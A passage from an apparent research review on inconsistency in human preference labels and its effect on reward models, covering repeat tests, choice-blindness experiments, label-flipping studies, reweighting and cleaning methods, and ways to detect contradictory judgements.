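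*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a repeat test from this work in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time (with a standard deviation of 6.8 points between people). For six of the nine, labels changed significantly more often in one direction than in the reverse, on a chi-square test of symmetry.

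That test is more informative than the 81.7%, because random errors alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The average expert changed about 37 labels. If the labels were yes-or-no, at least about 25 of those changes would have to go the same way to be significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such expert among the nine, so random errors can't be the whole explanation. But the test can't show that the experts had learned anything, because someone in a stricter mood during the second session would get the same result.

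Grading language-model outputs is closer to comparing chat responses than sorting pages into categories is. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied developers who did this kind of grading and reports that it led them to revise their criteria, which it calls criteria drift. The developers also graded inconsistently. Their criteria depended partly on the particular outputs, so a new model could prompt another revision. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are genuine drift or reactions to the specific outputs that people happened to see. If they are only reactions, a new batch could undo them, and there would be no particular reason to treat the latest standard as the right one.

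A rater's labels can change in a regular way without the rater learning the task or adopting a better standard, though the evidence here comes from one person. The expert who relabelled Sumerian myths for Shvets had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the three myths, the expert began the same label one step earlier or later than before about two to two and a half times as often as chance would predict.

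### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that the reasons raters give for changing their answers are not very reliable, so asking for them may not help us choose between these explanations. The experiment adapts a method from psychology in which people choose between photographs of two faces, and experimenters then secretly swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of those swaps at the time, a failure known as choice blindness.

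In Wu's study, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of chat responses. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants did not explicitly object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 people never objected at all. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

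Several language models sorted the explanations by which response they seemed to describe, with manual checks:

- 42 (21%) described the response on the page.
- 69 (34.5%) described the response the participant had really chosen.
- 71 (35.5%) were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it".
- 18 (9%) were the explicit objections.

When participants didn't object to a swap but gave a specific explanation, the explanation matched their real choice in 69 of 111 cases (62%). These participants seem to have remembered something about the response they chose, even if they didn't notice the swap or didn't think it worth mentioning. Only the other 42 cases clearly show people giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Nine people who never objected also described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% figure therefore overstates how many swaps fooled people, but 42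 clear cases are enough to make a rater's explanation weak evidence of what drove the choice.

Failing to notice a swap is also different from changing one's mind. Participants had already chosen, and nobody asked them to choose again. In ordinary labelling, where no one swaps the responses, the original choice would go into the dataset. However, Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. The same could happen with chat responses, but testing this would require showing the pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work.

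The experiment also doesn't establish Wu's claim that people construct their preferences while labelling. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were closely matched or that some of the work was careless. Participants also didn't report how strongly they preferred a response. Someone who found two answers about equally good has little reason to remember which one they picked.

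### When scores and choices conflict

If people construct preferences on the spot, the format of the question should affect the answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, appear to offer striking evidence of this. Some raters gave individual responses a score from 1 to 7, while others chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The two formats conflicted on 59.4% of 500 pairs. (The introduction gives 58% for people, but the results tables show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5, which did the same tasks.)

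Most of these conflicts involve a tie in only one format, such as when two responses both score 5 but the raters who compare them choose the first.

| Result for the 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| Tie in scores, clear choice in comparison | 27.5% |
| Different scores, tie in comparison | 17.5% |
| One response scores higher, the other wins the comparison | 14.2% |

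Only 14.2% of pairs are outright reversals, but they make up about a third of the pairs on which both formats gave a clear winner, so ties don't explain all of the conflict. Some of the ties were probably created when Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's scores and rounded to the nearest whole number, which would turn averages of 4.67 and 5.33 into a tie at 5.

More importantly, the result doesn't measure whether anyone contradicted themselves. Thirteen people gave the scores and another 13 made the comparisons, so differences between people could produce conflicts even if each person was consistent.

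As a baseline, a fourth rater using the paper's comparison format agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%). Changing both the people and the format therefore produced about as much agreement as changing only the people. Two panels of three should agree somewhat more than one person and a panel, so the format may still have had an effect, but a much smaller one than the 59.4% disagreement rate suggests.

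The same study's tests of reward models hint more strongly that format matters. One model was trained on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and each picked the best of 64 responses to new requests. When people compared responses directly, the model trained on choices improved the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 points and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. Each format seems to favour some qualities over others, which would fit constructed preferences. A test of whether individual raters reverse themselves would need the same people to use both formats and repeat their judgements in each.

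### Do different causes need different remedies?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should treat contradictory labels according to their cause. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and keep preferences that are real but weak. If wording or context drives the answers, they recommend improving how the task elicits them. For misunderstandings, they recommend better instructions or, in some cases, screening raters. If concept evolution is the cause, another possible remedy is to update the guideline and relabel the cases judged before the change.

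The wrong remedy can do harm. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that people interpret incomplete guidelines differently, and that screening workers does not solve this and can reject honest ones. Similarly, excluding every contradictory label as a non-attitude would remove many close calls, which show that two responses are nearly equal.

A statistician could reply that a richer noise model makes this sorting unnecessary. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

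Y(i,j,t) ~ f(μ(j) + δ(i,j), β(j), ρ(i), σ(i,j,t)).

Here μ is the shared view of the item and δ is this rater's stable departure from it. β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's general tendencies, and σ is noise that varies between occasions. A reward model with similar terms could give less weight to erratic raters and learn small score differences from close calls, without anyone having to decide which labels are non-attitudes.

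Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but object that a single noise distribution would treat an uninformative label the same as one that is informative in a particular context. They add that inconsistency is biased toward lenient harm judgements, but their evidence for this comes from the spread of a rater's scores, not from repeated judgements of the same case.

A larger difficulty is that the data may not contain enough information to estimate the extra terms separately. Chew and colleagues tested their framework on unusually rich data. Four people decided whether one sentence followed from another for 500 items and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations made sense, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates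 varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) and less between raters (0.30) and occasions (0.22). When they counted only labels later rejected by the same people who had given them, almost all the variation was between raters (1.19, against 0.05 for items).

That last estimate is very uncertain because it comes from four raters. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis also can't distinguish a change in someone's interpretation from the effect of circumstances on the day they checked their labels. Nor does the analysis directly test random utility. People were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, but a person can find an old answer defensible and still choose differently when asked to label the item again.

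A richer noise model therefore seems well suited to close calls and occasional lapses, which can mainly be handled by weighting judgements differently. It can also correct for display order if the developer shuffled and recorded the order. But no noise model can determine whether "helpful" should include guessing what a user means. If raters contradict their earlier judgements because the guideline doesn't cover this, the developer has to choose a rule.

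### Observations that would separate the explanations

A single repeat cannot identify the cause of an inconsistency, but combining repeats with small changes could narrow it down. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation and the corresponding remedy.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Contradictions also occur on obvious pairs, or disappear when the rater reads more slowly | Ask for a second look; screen raters who are persistently careless |
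| Close call | Contradictions become more common as responses get closer in quality, and a small improvement tips the choice | Keep the labels as evidence of a weak preference |
| No opinion | The rater chooses "no preference" when it is available, and small improvements make no difference | Exclude the labels or give them less weight |
| Preference built on the spot | A change of wording, order or format moves many raters the same way, and a fixed context makes answers steadier | Reword or redesign the task |
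| Changing standard | Most changes go in one direction, and the new answers last | Update the guideline and relabel earlier cases |

The causes can overlap, since a tired rater is probably more likely to rely on whatever comes to mind first. Chance can also produce what looks like a lasting change of standard. If a rater judged the same pair four times by tossing a coin, the answers would switch exactly once, as in A, A, B, B, 37.5% of the time. A changed standard becomes the more likely explanation only if many pairs switch at about the same point and in favour of the same quality.

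## What does self-contradiction do to a reward model?

Some contradictions are useful because a reward model has to learn how much better one response is than another, and a rater who sometimes reverses their preference shows that the two are close in quality. Random mistakes make the model underestimate differences in quality but don't change how it ranks the responses. Systematic errors do more damage because collecting more labels doesn't cancel them out.

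### What wavering reveals

Suppose a rater compares responses A and B many times and picks A 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model converts this to a one-point lead for A by taking the log of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Any two of this rater's answers match only 61% of the time, and that disagreement makes it possible to estimate the size of the lead. If the rater picked A every time, a three-point lead would fit the labels well, but any larger lead would fit them better, so the labels couldn't determine its size.

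Most of a rater's inconsistency appears in the data as conflicting labels on similar pairs, because developers don't ask one person to judge the same pair many times. A reward model pools these similar pairs in training.

The gap between reward scores matters in the next stage of training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the language model that RLHF aims to produce. The probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward score and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β at 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7, and a ten-point lead multiplies them by about 22,000. A developer who cleaned the labels until A always won could therefore end up with a model that almost never gives B, even though the rater prefers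 B about a quarter of the time.

### Random slips and errors that lean one way

Suppose the rater also misclicks 10% of the time, choosing the response they didn't want. The chance of a label for A becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685, and the lead that fits these labels is 0.78.

| True lead | Picks the better response | With 10% slips | Lead that fits the labels | Self-agreement without and with slips |
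|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 | 53%, 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 61%, 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 | 79%, 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 | 91%, 76% |

The order of the responses stays the same because the better one still wins more than half the time, as long as the slip rate is below 50%. But some leads shrink by a larger factor than others. With 10% slips, no response can win more than 90% of the time, so no lead can look larger than 2.2 points. This is harder to correct than uniform shrinkage, which the developer could offset by lowering β.

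The last column also shows that the main source of contradictions depends on how close the pair is. When the true lead is one point, slips raise the contradiction rate only from 39% to 43%, so most contradictions would have happened without them. When the lead is three points, slips raise the rate from 9% to 24% and account for most contradictions. Repeating one close pair can't distinguish slips from a weak preference, since a rater who picks A 68.5% of the time may have a one-point preference and slip, or a 0.78-point preference and never slip. Errors on very clear pairs can reveal slips, which is the reason for using golden questions, or test items with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models each rater with a number between 0, for random labelling, and 1, for choices that follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

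Some errors push labels consistently in one direction. A rater might, 10% of the time, pick the longer response without reading either. Two equally good responses should split the labels evenly, but the longer one would win 55% of them, which looks like a 0.2-point lead. A shorter response that is truly better by less than 0.22 points would still score lower. Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score, and adding raters doesn't help if they share the habit. Inconsistent raters who judge harm too leniently would also cause this kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 18.6% of verdicts changed, but this doesn't establish that such leniency occurs.

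Xu and colleagues tested patterned errors by flipping labels according to features of each response pair, such as length. They trained a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. On a dataset where the better response is usually obvious, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the model's accuracy on clean test pairs from 98.9% to 93.5%. But its win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model, fell much further, from 87% to 34%. The same test with random flips would be needed to show how much of that fall came from the pattern.

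### How accurate can a reward model look?

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it correctly predicts held-out labels. Those labels contain contradictions too, so even a perfect model can't reach 100%. The rate at which raters agree with themselves gives a rough estimate of the limit.

For each pair, let a be the chance that the rater gives their more usual answer, which is between 50% and 100%. The best possible predictor always predicts the usual answer, so it matches a single label with chance a. The rater's self-agreement on that pair is a² + (1 − a)², which is never more than a and equals a only when a is 50% or 100%. Averaged over all pairs, the best possible accuracy is therefore at least the self-agreement s.

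There is also an upper limit. Self-agreement as a function of a is a curve that bends upwards, so for a given s, average accuracy is highest when every pair has the same a. Solving s = a² + (1 − a)² for a gives

s ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2.

The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* puts the best possible accuracy between 68% and 80%. It would be 68% if the rater were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, and 80% if the rater gave their usual answer 80% of the time on every pair. Real datasets fall in between. If half the pairs had a three-point gap and half had a half-point gap, self-agreement would be 72% and the best possible accuracy 79%.

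For the "much better" labels in that study, the limit lies between 74% and 85%. The best reward model reached 72.8%, so it may have had room to improve by as little as 1 point or as much as 12.

The same formula applies to agreement between raters if a is the chance that a randomly chosen rater gives the majority answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A model that scores responses the same way for every rater could therefore predict at most 73% to 84% of such labels, depending on the mix of pairs. The formula defines the usual answer as correct, so if raters usually pick the longer response out of habit, a model has to copy that habit to reach the limit.

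### What happens when someone flips the labels on purpose?

Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. Before training, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one on 8,552 untouched test pairs. DeBERTa lost half its margin at 16.3% swapped labels and Gemma at 32.6%.

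Accuracy changed little, with DeBERTa's falling by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. This fits the arithmetic above, since flips shrink the gaps but accuracy depends only on the order. The arithmetic also predicts roughly where the margin should halve if a model fits the labels exactly. A very small gap halves at 25% flips and a three-point gap at 15%. DeBERTa's estimated halving point is in that range. Gemma's is too high for a gap of any size, so something besides the labels must have limited its margins, perhaps the single pass of training. Wu also estimated these halving points from a curve fitted to just five flip rates, none between 30% and 50%. I would not conclude from these estimates that larger models tolerate more noise.

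Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong before Wu flipped any, because Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed only about 63% of the time. On that estimate, 23% to 26% of the labels were wrong when DeBERTa's margin halved. This is slightly less than the existing noise plus the share flipped, because some flips correct a wrong label. The existing noise could be higher. If the researchers and raters had the same preferences and made mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about 25% of the time.

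A reward model's accuracy can change little even when many of its preferences change. With 10% of the labels flipped, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, though two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starts would also rank some pairs differently.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left much of the signal intact and changed DeBERTa's preferred response on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed the preferred response on 40%. Wu therefore argues that errors on close calls are the most harmful, and these are also the pairs people are most likely to mislabel.

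The experiment doesn't quite test that, because Wu flipped every label in the chosen group. The simulated rater is therefore self-consistent, always picking the worse response in that group, while a rater who wavers on close calls would pick each response some of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an occasional random slip on a close call should do little harm, because the label was already nearly random. The result is better evidence about raters who systematically misjudge subtle differences, for instance by rewarding confident wording over accuracy.

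To test whether noisy reward models lead to worse answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests, took the one each model scored highest, and scored these picks with the clean reward model. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random response, though this is somewhat inflated because the same model did the picking and the scoring. The gain shrank for models with higher flip rates, to about zero at 50%. Every model's score for its own pick also kept rising as it chose from more responses, even at 50% flips. This would happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 draws tends to be higher than the highest of four, so it needn't be the worrying sign Wu takes it for.

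The ordinary correlation between reward and length also rose with noise, from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% flips, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. The rise from 0.16 to 0.39 that Wu emphasizes compares two different kinds of correlation. At 50% the labels contain no information, so the remaining correlation presumably comes from the model's starting point.

### An early test with translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) traced rater inconsistency from the labels to the finished model in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier attempt to improve an online shop's translations with 148,000 customer star ratings had produced disappointing results, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

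The researchers took sentences from German TED talks and had two systems translate them into English. They chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two hundred of the translations and 100 of the pairs appeared twice, in different sections of the task.

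The students' average self-agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51 for pairs and 0.40 for ratings. If there were only two answers, both equally common, an alpha of 0.51 would mean that about 75% of judgements matched, but the third option makes this conversion rough. Self-agreement varied so much between students that the difference between the formats could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The students agreed with each other far less than with themselves.

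Kreutzer and colleagues then dropped the raters with the lowest self-agreement, which left 8 of 16 for the ratings and 5 of 14 for the pairs. They trained a reward estimator on each set of labels and measured how its scores for 1,314 other translations correlated with the number of edits each translation needed to match a reference. Good translations need fewer edits, so a more negative correlation is better. Finally, they used the estimators to train the translation system and measured the result with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations.

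| | Five-point ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha), all raters | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, self-consistent raters only | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of reward with edits, all raters | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Correlation, self-consistent raters only | −0.234 | −0.126 |
| BLEU after training, all raters (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| BLEU after training, self-consistent raters only | 28.1 | not reported |

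Filtering made the remaining raters agree much more with each other but barely changed the estimators' correlations. The correlation rose slightly for the estimator based on ratings and fell slightly for the one based on pairs. Sampling error on each correlation is about 0.03, so neither change is convincing. The translations didn't improve at all.

More consistent ratings would probably have helped little. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained estimators on noise-free labels, which they simulated by comparing each translation with a reference, and these produced BLEU scores of 28.2 and 27.8. Perfect consistency would have added about a tenth of a point. The estimators' main problem was that they had only 800 translations to learn from. When the researchers gave the translation system unlimited noise-free rewards, it reached 32.5.

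The study may understate what filtering could do for chat data. Kreutzer and colleagues combined several raters' judgements on each item, which already removes much of the random error, whereas many preference datasets have only one label per pair. They also drew about 80% of the estimators' training examples from a separate set of automatically scored translations, which diluted the effect of any change in the human labels. But the same trade-off applies to chat data, because excluding inconsistent raters leaves less data to train on, and much less if half or more of all raters are excluded.

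### Weighting raters and correcting flips

Newer methods are designed to keep the data and reduce the influence of the bad labels. None of those below includes a second look by the rater.

One approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is, as RGPO does in Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. RGPO starts with a guess at the right label for each pair and works out how often each rater gives that label. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to raters who matched the earlier guesses more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. RGPO then drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie, and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training if reliable raters agree on them.

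Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets, with two language models, three training methods and three measures of quality. RGPO raised the score in 32 of the 36 combinations and lowered it in four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, but ten of those came from one training method, SimPO, which performed very badly on one of the datasets without RGPO. In a typical case, RGPO raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with ordinary DPO on the MultiPref dataset from 43.7% to 46.6% on a set of difficult requests.

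It isn't clear that RGPO's gains came from knowing which raters are reliable. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the ratings listed first in each record as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. RGPO still helped. They point to systematic differences between these positions, but much of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Simply removing the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised the 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain on that measure.

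How much the method discounts disagreement also matters. In the version that worked best, a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters counts 58% as much as a unanimous one. A version that counts it only 3% as much did no better than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weaker training overall, because smaller weights produce smaller updates. The result is also consistent with close votes containing information that the model needs.

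RGPO's main weakness for this report's question is that it scores raters by their agreement with other people, so someone with steady but unusual tastes gets a low score, just like someone who clicks at random. *RE-PO* (2025) has a related problem, because its reliability estimates fall when a rater's labels conflict with the preferences the model is learning. It found that most of MultiPref's 227 raters were largely reliable and identified a small group to discount. Neither method uses repeated judgements, which could distinguish the erratic members of that group from those who just disagree.

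Another approach estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. If a pair's label has a chance ε of being flipped, and the model estimates a chance p that the recorded winner is truly preferred, the chance of seeing that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This is the same calculation that turned 73% into 68.5%. Training with this formula undoes the shrinkage if ε is right. A pair with ε at 50% has no influence on training, and above 50% the method treats the label as reversed. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model currently scores them.

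With 40% of labels flipped, their method still chose the better response on 70.8% of test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, compared with 51.9% for DPO. However, this test favours the method, because they generated the flips from features of the pairs using the same kind of formula that the method uses to detect them. Without added flips, the method raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate barely changed (66.9% against 67.0%). On the other dataset it rose from 87.0% to 88.7%.

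ε is hard to determine for real raters. A 68.5% preference could reflect a one-point lead with slips or a smaller lead without them, and the method distinguishes these only by assuming that certain features cause errors. If long responses are hard to compare because they are about equally good, the correction will exaggerate the differences between them.

### Removing doubtful pairs

Developers can also use other models to find and delete bad labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automated cleaning methods on four datasets. Removing suspicious pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. The best method removed a pair when most of a committee of six existing reward models disagreed with its label. On HH-RLHF, this raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.0 to 7.3, according to a separate reward model. The gains on UltraFeedback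 and HelpSteer2 were much smaller.

Cleaning can easily do harm. On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 cleaning methods produced a lower average score than no cleaning. Removing the pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, for example, lowered the score from 6.5 to 5.7.

Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee marked as unreliable. Many had poor requests, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them, rather than wrong labels. These resemble the "Hello" example from PRISM, where raters probably had no real preference to report. Reversing the label on such a pair replaces one arbitrary answer with another. Some of the marked labels were also correct.

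Using reward models to choose the data and another reward model to grade the result is somewhat circular. If the models share a bias that people don't have, the committee will remove labels that conflict with it, and the grader will score the result highly. GPT-4o also rated the committee's version better or tied in 65% to 77% of comparisons, which is some reassurance, although a rate that includes ties can exceed 50% even when nothing has improved. As Yeh and Li acknowledge, nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many good labels the methods removed.

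A simpler rule would keep only the pairs on which people agree. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated two-legged walker. Fifty people judged each of 200 pairs of short clips for how well the walker stood, walked or ran. The researchers trained the walker on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random. The table gives performance relative to training on a hand-written reward, where 1 means equal performance.

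| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs on two of the three tasks, and on the third the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that training only on high-agreement pairs does not meaningfully improve the result. A plausible reason is that people agree about obvious pairs, and a model trained only on those learns little about finer distinctions. The pairs with the least agreement did worst on all three tasks. The test covered a single round of feedback on a simulated body, and it measured agreement between people, not whether each rater was consistent. But keeping only the pairs that raters judge the same way twice could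 also leave a model with little information about finer distinctions, because those pairs are disproportionately easy.

### Repeats or new pairs?

When random slips reverse a fraction f of a rater's labels, each label on a close call keeps only (1 − 2f)² of its information about how much better one response is than the other. At a 10% slip rate, labels keep 64% of that information, so a developer needs about 1.6 times as many to learn as much. At 20%, they keep 36%, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many.

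A second look at every label costs about as much as doubling the dataset. Even if it removed every slip, it would beat buying new pairs only if more than about 15% of labels were slips. No second look removes them all, so the threshold is higher in practice. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied a 20% error rate, but that rate includes wavering on close calls, which a second look can't and shouldn't remove.

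Asking again about only the most suspicious labels is much cheaper. Al Forhad and Shi (2026) simulated this for image classification in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, with a fixed budget and an annotator who was wrong 30% of the time. Spending a fifth of the budget on asking the same annotator about doubtful images again gave better results than spending it all on new ones. In a version where the annotator confused particular handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, final accuracy was 85% with targeted repeats, 74% with random repeats and 70% with none. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, the method for choosing repeats made little difference.

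Goh and Mueller (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *ActiveLab*, using several simulated annotators who labelled a robot's sensor readings. Allowing repeat labels was never worse than labelling only new examples, and they call it vital once more than 20% of labels are wrong. They note that a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues found the opposite, and suggest that it lacked a good way to choose which examples to relabel.

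These simulations make repeats look more useful than they would be for preference labels, because every image has a correct answer and the simulated annotators' errors are independent across repeats. But a person who misunderstood the guideline will probably misunderstand it again, and a close comparison may have no correct answer.

Adding more pairs has limits too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model. Training on 290,000 carefully selected pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. The selection changed the requests and responses as well as the labels, so this result doesn't show how much harm label errors do, but it suggests that large amounts of unchecked data won't make up for them.

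Some repeats are worth paying for just to measure how noisy the labels are. Four hundred repeats, spread across raters and across easy and hard pairs, would be enough to estimate overall self-agreement to within about four percentage points. The developer should choose them at random, because asking again about only some answers can distort the gaps that the reward model learns.

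## How can a system find contradictions worth flagging?

A flag is a request for a rater to look again at a judgement that seems inconsistent. It is worth sending when a second look is likely to improve the label. That is the case when the rater slipped on a clear comparison, but usually not when they gave opposite answers on a close one.

Detection methods differ in how much they rely on the rater's own answers versus a model's output. The table lists the methods that rely least on a model first.

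| Method | Data it needs | Where the system's own opinion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | A second judgement of the same pair, with the first answer hidden | The rule for what counts as the same case |
| Cycles | Separate comparisons of at least three responses to one request | The assumption that one ranking should fit all the answers |
| Neighbouring cases | Many labels per rater and a measure of similarity | The claim that two different cases deserve the same answer |
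| Model of the rater's past labels | A set of earlier labels from each rater | The model's guess about what those labels imply |
| Reward model or committee | One label per pair | The verdict on which response is better |

### Exact repeats

Asking a rater the same question again doesn't require a model to judge anything, but it finds contradictions only in the labels that a developer pays to have repeated. If a developer repeats 500 of 10,000 labels and a fifth of the answers change, the system finds 100 contradictions. At the same rate, repeating the other 9,500 would find about 1,900 more. A repeat also can't show which of the two answers was the mistake.

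Repeats are therefore more useful for showing which kinds of label are unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used them this way when it left "slightly better" labels out of its model tests. Flagging could follow a narrower rule based on strength ratings. If a rater calls A "much better" on Monday and B "much better" on Thursday, the pair is worth rechecking, whereas two opposite "slightly better" labels probably reflect a close call.

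Even when two items have identical text, the developer has to decide whether they count as the same case. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) includes over 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which the prompt and both responses stay the same but a different context reverses the preference. Labelling tasks often leave the context unstated. If a rater imagines a child asking the question the first time and a student the second, opposite judgements may both be correct. Both may also be correct if the guideline changed between them.

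### Cycles

If a rater compares three responses two at a time and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences. As *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) points out, a system can count such cycles from the comparisons alone.

The usual measure is Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, which *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like to see labels on maps, calculates separately for each participant. If T is the number of three-way cycles and T_max the largest number possible, then

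ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

With n responses, the maximum number of cycles, T_max, is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Five responses give ten comparisons and at most five cycles. A rater who tosses a coin for every comparison would average 2.5 cycles and a score of about 0.5.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes looking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which takes less work than repeating comparisons, but it doesn't test the idea on real raters. Random answers to three comparisons avoid a cycle 75% of the time if the rater has to choose, and 48% of the time if ties are allowed. Amidei concludes that the method doesn't suit forced choices.

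Checking for cycles also misses most slips. If the rater's true order is A, B, C, a single slip on A and B produces the order B, A, C, and a single slip on B and C produces A, C, B. Both look consistent. A single slip creates a cycle only if it is on A and C. With a 10% slip rate, 27% of triples contain at least one slip, but only 9% show a cycle. However, a slip between the best and worst of three responses is the one most worth correcting.

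A single cycle among three responses doesn't show which comparison to question, because reversing any of the three restores a ranking. Comparing more responses can help. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the rater mistakenly prefers D to A, that comparison belongs to two three-response cycles and every other comparison to at most one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) applies this principle to a language model that judges responses. It argues that comparisons in more cycles are more likely to be wrong, and looks for a large set of comparisons that contains no cycle.

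That reasoning assumes that a correct ranking exists. Amidei describes someone who prefers sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, but C to A for its fluency. This person has changed criteria but hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Amidei warns that cycles are a poorer measure when the criterion is as broad as overall quality, which is what many preference labels record. The method also doesn't work on many datasets, because they contain only one pair per request or derive their comparisons from rankings.

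### Neighbouring cases

A system can find contradictions in ordinary data by searching for similar cases that the same rater has judged, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with embeddings. For preference labels, it also has to match responses across comparisons, to identify which response in the later pair corresponds to the one the rater chose earlier.

Embeddings reflect topic and wording, but a small change in wording can change the correct answer. The questions "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and "What does ROM stand for in computing?" are nearly identical but need different answers. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected contrast pairs like this from datasets of answers, translations, summaries and paraphrases. They kept instructions with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 to get pairs that were similar but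 not equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, treated PluriHarms prompts as similar at 0.7 or above. The two studies used different embedding models, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the overlap suggests a cut-off alone won't separate rewordings from real differences.

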